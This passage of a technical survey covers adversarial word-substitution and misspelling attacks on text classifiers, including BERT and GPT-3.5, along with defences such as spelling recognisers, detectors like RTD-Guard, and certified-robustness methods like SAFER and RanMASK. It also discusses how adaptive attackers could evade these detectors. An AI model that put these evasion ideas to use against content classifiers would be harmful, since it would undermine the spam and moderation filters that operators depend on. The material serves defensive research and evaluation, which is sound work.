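Training on token swaps nearly tripled the number of swaps an attacker needed but did not help against insertions. Training on insertions almost eliminated the weakness to insertions but made token-swap attacks slightly easier. Shifting the embeddings helped much less against token swaps than training on actual swaps did. In the models that rate a chatbot's answers, the methods gave better protection against attacks they weren't trained on. For example, training on insertions raised the number of token swaps needed from 94 to 142.

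These models aren't classifiers, and an unrelated sentence is a weaker attack than words chosen to look harmless. Still, the results suggest that a spam filter trained only on synonym swaps could remain vulnerable to good words or hidden stories. Spam filters that retrain on reported email partly avoid this problem because they learn from whatever edits spammers use.

### Correcting the spelling first

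Input cleaning tries to undo an edit before the text reaches the classifier. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a small network in front of the classifier to work out which word each misspelled string stands for. The network reads a word's first letter, last letter and the letters between them without their order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" give it the same input.

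Their attack could add, drop, swap or replace letters inside a word, leaving the first and last letters alone. It tried every such edit until one changed the answer. The table shows BERT's accuracy on short film reviews:

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typing errors | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
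| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser with a larger backup | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recogniser with a neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training barely helped, even though they kept adding new misspelled examples as the classifier changed. The classifier learned to handle the misspellings in its training data but not misspellings of other words.

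The last two rows differ in how they handle a word the recogniser can't identify. One version passes the word to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and the other replaces it with "a". The first gets fewer words wrong (6.9% compared with 10.6%), but the second protects the classifier slightly better. This is because an attacker can try many misspellings of a word, and each different output from the recogniser is another chance to fool the classifier. Replacing every unknown word with "a" removes most of those chances. It also removes unfamiliar names, which lowered accuracy on unedited text by five points in a task that compares two sentences.

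Pruthi and colleagues explain the results by how many different outputs an attacker can cause, so the attack seems to have searched against the recogniser and classifier together. This makes the 75.0% more convincing than a test on old misspellings would be. But the recogniser's design closely fits the edits in the test, which did not include changing the first letter, splitting a word with a space or inserting an invisible character. Spelling correction also does not help against synonyms such as "sumptuous", which are spelled correctly.

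### Looking for words that don't belong

Detectors for synonym attacks often change suspicious words and watch how the classifier reacts. Mozes and colleagues use the fact that attacks tend to introduce rare words:

1. Replace each word below a frequency threshold with a more common word of similar meaning.
2. Submit both the received text and the new version to the classifier.
3. Flag the text if the score for its original label falls by more than a set amount.

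In the review that PWWS had changed to "impertinent odoriferous and playful", the method restored "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa again labelled the review positive with 99.9% confidence. Across four attacks on RoBERTa, the detector caught 76% to 92% of the successful adversarial examples on IMDB and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unedited reviews. On the shorter SST-2 reviews, it caught 57% to 75% and wrongly flagged 11.4% of unedited ones. The detector needs one extra query per text.

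*RTD-Guard*, from March 2026, finds suspicious words with ELECTRA, a language model that learned to spot words that another model had replaced. It masks the five tokens that look most out of place and queries the classifier again. If c is the label of the received text x, and x_m is the masked version, the detection score is

S = [F_c(x) − F_c(x_m)]²

The usual threshold is 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the classifier's confidence. In one news story, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier labelled the story "world" instead of "science and technology". Masking most of the new words restored the correct label with 96% confidence.

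The paper compares several detectors on AG News stories edited to fool BERT. The table shows the share of attacks that four of them caught when each had a 10% false alarm rate, and the time they took to process 2,444 texts:

| What the detector measures | TextFooler | BAE | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How predictable the text is to GPT-2 | 69.5% | 23.0% | 123 s |
| Score change after replacing rare words | 82.4% | 65.0% | 78 s |
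| Score changes after deleting each word in turn | 96.5% | 91.4% | 384 s |
| Score change after masking five words (RTD-Guard) | 97.5% | 98.1% | 35 s |

Across all three datasets and four attacks, RTD-Guard caught 96.3% to 100% of the adversarial examples, including those from Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler. It makes two queries per text, one more than ordinary classification. Adding the detector made the process about four times slower than running the classifier alone, which took 8.9 seconds, although the paper calls the detector's running time only marginally longer than the classifier's.

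BAE's results show that detection depends heavily on the choice of attack. BAE takes its substitutes from a language model, so GPT-2 assigns them high probability. As a result, the first detector missed more than three-quarters of them, even though BAE wasn't designed to avoid it.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Attacks may be much rarer in practice than in the test Mozes and colleagues used, which had equal numbers of attacked and unedited texts. A 10% false alarm rate that seems acceptable in such a test may therefore be too high for real use. Suppose a website receives 100,000 comments and 1 in 1,000 is an attack. A detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate would catch 90 attacks and wrongly flag 4,995 other comments.

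- It flags 90 of the 100 attacked comments.
- It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 comments.
- Of the 5,085 flagged comments, only 90, or 1.8%, are attacks.

If attacked and ordinary comments were equally common, 95% of the flags would be correct. If only 1 comment in 1,000 were attacked, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct. At the same attack rate, a detector that caught every attack but had a 10% false alarm rate would do worse than the one in the example, because fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

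The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next. Blocking every flagged comment would remove nearly 5,000 ordinary ones. Classifying a cleaned version of each flagged comment instead does much less harm, because cleaning an ordinary text rarely changes its label. When Mozes and colleagues replaced the rare words in unedited texts, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 points on SST-2.

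### When the attacker adapts to the detector

A detector adds another condition for the attacker to meet. If D(x′) = 1 means that the detector flags the edited text, the attacker now needs

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and D(x′) = 0

along with the usual constraints. The attacker may not even need to know that a detector exists. If the public service runs every text through it, each query tests the classifier and detector together, and the search will favour edits that get past both.

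Wang, Xiong and He (2021) wrote in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* that earlier text detectors had been tested only against attackers who didn't know about them. They tested the rare-word method with and without letting the attacks query it, using five attacks on a convolutional network that classifies AG News stories. After the method replaced the rare words, the network classified 76% to 80% of the attacked stories correctly when the attacks couldn't query the detector, but only 43% to 51% when they could. That is not much better than the 35% to 44% without any defence, probably because the attacks could switch to common words, which the method doesn't replace.

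Their own detector makes 25 copies of each text and replaces many of the words in each copy with random synonyms. It adds up the classifier's scores for the copies and flags the text if the combined answer differs from the classifier's answer for the text itself. Like the copies that Hauser and colleagues used, these break up the combination of words that the attack found. Accuracy on attacked stories was 84% to 88% when the attacker ignored the detector and 81% to 89% when the attacker could query it.

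This is better evidence than most detectors have, but it covers only one dataset and one older network. The random copies also make the detector's answers vary, which may disrupt the attacks. An attacker could submit each candidate several times and average the answers, but Wang and colleagues don't report testing this. The method also uses 26 queries per text, which would take a lot of computation if the classifier were a large language model.

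*RTD-Guard* reports no test with an attacker who knows about the detector; the attacks it tests query only the classifier. Anyone can download ELECTRA, so an attacker could use it to reject substitutes that look out of place, or could edit many more than five words so that masking five isn't enough. Either method might lower the 96.3% to 100% detection rate, but it would also leave the attacker fewer edits to choose from, so the drop might be small or large.

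Even a test with an adaptive attacker can make a defence look stronger than it is if the search stops early. Tamber and colleagues let their attacks run for up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates at each step. For the models that find passages for a search engine, combining four kinds of adversarial training raised the average number of typing errors an attack needed from 63 to 163, but the attacks' success rate fell only from 99.7% to 93.5%. A 100-step limit would probably have made the defence look far stronger. A longer or better search could overturn any of these results, unless someone proves that no allowed edit changes the answer.

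## Can a classifier be proved safe against word swaps?

Testing can't prove that a classifier is safe against word swaps, because a text has too many versions to try. If each word in a 20-word review has five possible substitutes, the review has 6²⁰ versions (about 3.7 × 10¹⁵), counting the original. Checking them all at 1,000 versions per second would take more than 100,000 years. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives a median of 10³¹ versions for IMDB reviews, with at most eight substitutes per word.

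An attack tries a tiny fraction of these, so its failure doesn't rule out an error elsewhere. To measure how much attacks miss, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, chose a set of edits small enough to search completely. They allowed up to three typing errors in a short film review, each replacing a character with a neighbouring key, which gives at most 1.4 million versions. These are the accuracies of a small convolutional network:

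| Training | No attack | HotFlip attack | Every allowed edit tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Verifiable (explained below) | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training gave the best result against HotFlip, but the full search found errors on most of the reviews that the model had still classified correctly under HotFlip. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned the answer from negative to positive, an edit that HotFlip did not find. With synonyms instead of typing errors, the sets of possible edits were far smaller. The gap between the two tests was also far smaller, with accuracy of 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under the full search.

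For larger sets, researchers look for a proof that covers every version without listing them. Certified accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower limit on robustness, while accuracy under an attack is an upper limit:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst allowed edits ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

### Drawing a box around the substitutes

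Jia et al. and Huang et al. both used interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition. It replaces each number inside the network with a range certain to contain it, whatever words the attacker picks.

In each dimension of the embedding, the values for a word and its substitutes span a range from lowest to highest. Together, these ranges form a box that contains all their embeddings. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so its output is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at the low end of their ranges and inputs with negative weights are at the high end. The output is highest when these are reversed.

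Suppose a text consists only of the word "superb", which has three allowed substitutes. The table uses invented two-dimensional embeddings and two alternative layers. With either layer, a score above zero means "positive".

| Word | Embedding (x₁, x₂) | Layer A: 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 | Layer B: −2x₁ − x₂ + 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (1, 1) | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| fantastic | (1.05, 0.95) | 1.65 | 1.05 |
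| wondrous | (1.15, 1.10) | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| sumptuous | (1, 2) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Box | x₁ from 1 to 1.15, x₂ from 0.95 to 2 | 0.50 to 1.85 | −0.20 to 1.15 |

For layer A, the lowest score is 2 × 1 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5. This is above zero, so no allowed swap can change the label. For layer B, the lowest score is −2 × 1.15 − 2 + 4.1 = −0.2, so the proof fails, although all four words score above zero. This lowest score occurs at the corner of the box at (1.15, 2), where there is no word, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists.

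In a real network, the ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next. The text gets a certificate if, after the last layer, the lowest score for the correct label is above the highest score for every other label. Because each word has its own box, the calculation covers all combinations of swaps at once. Plain boxes would also allow every character to change at the same time. To account for a limit on the number of edits, Huang and colleagues started from a tighter shape, built from the versions of the text with a single edit and stretched to cover the permitted number.

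The calculation takes about as long as classifying the text twice. Jia and colleagues checked 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while a genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

### Training for tight bounds

The ranges are usually too wide to prove anything about an ordinary network. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

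where κ sets the balance between the two. They started with small boxes and let them grow during training. The network also learned to transform the embeddings so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly swapped words | 35.2% | 0.3% |
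| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true figure could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2% for the network trained on random swaps, but it lies within a range of less than one point for the network trained with interval bounds. However, training with interval bounds lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%, and each round of training took two to four times as long.

A simpler defense would give every word the same embedding as its synonyms, so that a swap changes nothing. Because synonyms form chains, this would also merge words with different meanings. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

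Both teams used small networks. The ranges tend to widen with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried the method on BERT and found the bounds too loose to use.

### Voting over random substitutions

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied it to word swaps as follows:

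1. For each word, make a set of up to 100 similar words, found by following chains of synonyms.
2. Create 5,000 random versions of the text, replacing each word with one drawn from its set.
3. Classify all the versions and output the most common label.
4. Issue a certificate if the winning margin is larger than any allowed swap could overturn.

The method works because synonyms have similar sets. If an attacker changes "superb" to "sumptuous", the random versions still draw mostly on the same words, so the vote can't change much. Write p_c(X) for the share of random versions of text X that get label c, and X′ for the attacked text. A word's overlap is the share of its set that also belongs to the set of its synonym, taking the synonym with the least in common. Ye and colleagues proved that for an attacker who changes at most R words,

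|p_c(X′) − p_c(X)| ≤ q, where q = 1 − (overlap₁ × overlap₂ × … × overlap_R)

using the R words with the smallest overlaps. The correct label can lose at most q and its closest rival can gain at most q, so the text is safe if the margin between them is more than 2q.

Suppose the attacker can change two words, each with an overlap of 90%. Then q = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and the margin must be more than 0.38. With two labels, this means more than 69% of the random versions must get the correct label. Since 5,000 versions give only an estimate of the true shares, the paper's formula adds 0.046 to the required margin. This raises the required share to about 71%.

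With more changes, the guarantee soon runs out. At 90% overlap, seven changed words give q = 0.52, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Ye and colleagues nevertheless let the attacker change every word that has a synonym. That can work only if most overlaps are close to 100%, which requires large sets. But large sets contain less similar words, and these make the random versions harder to classify. The table shows this for a convolutional network on IMDB:

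| Largest set size | Accuracy on unedited text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT as the classifier, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35%. Ordinary BERT had 91% accuracy on unedited reviews, and TextFooler cut that to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, a convolutional network's certified accuracy was only 24.9%, though this was better than the 14.0% Ye and colleagues got with Jia and colleagues' method.

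Certified accuracies are comparable only if they cover the same substitutes. Jia and colleagues' method certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews in their own paper and 79.7% in Ye and colleagues' test, which used a different synonym list. The loss of accuracy on unedited text also varies. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's accuracy on such text fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness rose.

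### Hiding words instead of replacing them

SAFER requires the defender to know the attacker's synonym list in advance. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with a method called RanMASK. RanMASK hides randomly chosen words in many copies of the text, classifies the copies and takes a vote. A changed word has no effect on a copy that hides it, whether the attacker used a synonym, an unrelated word or a misspelling.

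If a text has h words, each copy shows k of them and the attacker changes d, the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. The method issues a certificate if

p − βΔ > 0.5

Here p is the share of copies of the original text that get the correct label, and β is the share that get it among copies that show at least one position the attacker changes. The left side is therefore the share of all copies that hide every change and get the correct label. If that is more than half, the changes can't overturn the vote.

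An average AG News story has 43 words. If each copy shows four of them and the attacker changes five, then Δ = 0.40, so 60% of the copies hide all the changes. For a certificate, about five-sixths of those copies must get the correct label. If the attacker changes seven words, fewer than half of the copies hide all the changes, and no certificate is possible.

Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of AG News stories against changes to any five words, and more than half of SST-2 reviews against changes to any two. These guarantees hold only with high probability, because the method estimates p and β from samples. The true β also depends on which words the attacker chooses.

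Hiding most of the text makes it harder to classify. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reduced the share of hidden words on AG News from 90% to 30%, which improved accuracy on unedited stories. But at 30%, each copy of a 43-word story shows 30 words, so even a single changed word is visible in 70% of the copies, which is too many for the certificate to hold.

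A guarantee against any change of two words can also be too strong. A classifier with this guarantee for the positive review "A superb cast lifts this charming story" must also wrongly label the review positive when "sinks" replaces "lifts".

Random masking is still in use. *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to models that rank texts.

### Certificates for a large language model

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can also be applied to a large language model behind a public interface. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, first released in December 2025, tested this with GPT-3.5:

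1. A language model picks out the most important words, and the method discards the rest.
2. The method hides random words and fills the gaps with similar ones, producing 1,000 versions.
3. It groups the versions by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. GPT-3.5 classifies those versions, and the vote determines the certified radius, the number of words that an attacker could change without changing the answer.

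The table gives the average certified radius, in words, for 2,000 texts from each dataset. GSM8K contains maths problems, so it tests answers rather than labels. SelfDenoise, the earlier method in the comparison, uses a language model to fill the gaps.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

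CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise at producing the versions, because it takes most of its substitutes from WordNet instead of a language model. It still needs up to 1,000 classifications per text. The paper shows certified accuracy only in a graph, and an average radius can't replace it, because two texts with radii of 3 and 0 have the same average as two with radii of 1.5.

The radii are also better read as estimates than as proofs. The proof assumes that hiding a changed word removes its effect on the filled-in text, but WordNet's suggestions depend on the hidden word, so the change can still affect the version that GPT-3.5 reads. The calculation also needs a worst-case value for how often visible changes alter the answer, and Wang and colleagues instead use an approximation that assumes independence. Finally, the radius applies to the shortened text. An attacker edits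 the full text, and one edit might change which words the first step keeps.

Wang and colleagues also attacked Vicuna, an open language model, with CluCERT as the defence. The TextBugger attack succeeded on 29.8% of AG News stories and 41.3% of SST-2 reviews, compared with 47.1% and 52.3% with RanMASK. These results cover only one attack, and the certification test used a different model.

### When "certified" accuracy comes from an attack

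Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, published in June, returned to small networks. Their method limits how steeply the output can rise or fall as the embeddings change, and how quickly that slope can itself change. For a change δ in the embeddings, the output F satisfies

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

where Mⱼ is a limit on the slope in dimension j, and Tⱼₖ is a limit on how quickly the slopes change. Training adds a penalty for large values of M and T.

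The paper's own definitions imply that the second term makes the guarantees looser, although the paper says it makes them tighter. M limits the slope at every possible input, not just at the original text. If the slope is never more than 3, moving an embedding by 0.1 can't change the output by more than 0.3, however much the slope varies along the way. The first term is therefore a sufficient bound on its own. Penalising T may still help the network learn a smoother function.

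Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics. This figure is the network's accuracy under the particle swarm attack, measured on 1,000 texts that it had classified correctly beforehand. The paper doesn't report the share of texts that the bound proves safe.

The network classified only 63.3% of unedited texts correctly, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack across all texts would therefore be about 0.633 × 0.907 = 57%. The best rival, an earlier method that limits only M, reportedly scored 67.3% under the same attack. None of the rivals' figures is higher than their accuracy on unedited text, which suggests that those figures count all texts and that the comparison may mix two measures. If so, S-GBT did worse than the earlier method on this test, not 23.4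 points better.

The paper lists its hardware, a single A100 graphics processor, but not its training times. The penalty on T also has no effect on many common networks whose outputs are made up of straight segments, because the slope is constant within each segment.

### What a certificate leaves out

Even a correct proof covers only the edits in its stated set. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word, while TextFooler considers up to 50. In the invented example, the box around "superb" doesn't include "stately", so the certificate for layer A gives no protection against it. (Its embedding is (1, 3), which layer A scores at −0.5.)

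These proofs compare texts of the same length, position by position, so they also don't cover paraphrases that add or move words. This excludes attacks in which a spammer adds good words or hidden stories.

Certificates based on voting also carry a small risk of error. Ye and colleagues accepted up to a 1% chance of wrongly certifying a text, and Wang and colleagues accepted up to 5%. Interval bounds don't have this risk, but they work only on networks small enough to keep the ranges narrow.

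Within these limits, an operator could use certificates on incoming messages without knowing which ones an attacker has edited. If the allowed swaps work in both directions, as Ye and colleagues assume, a certificate for a received text means that the classifier gives the same label to every text that listed swaps could have turned into it, including the unedited original. The label may still be wrong, but not because of the swaps. The operator could send messages without a certificate to a person to check. With Jia and colleagues' network, these would include about 7% of ordinary reviews that it labels correctly but can't certify.
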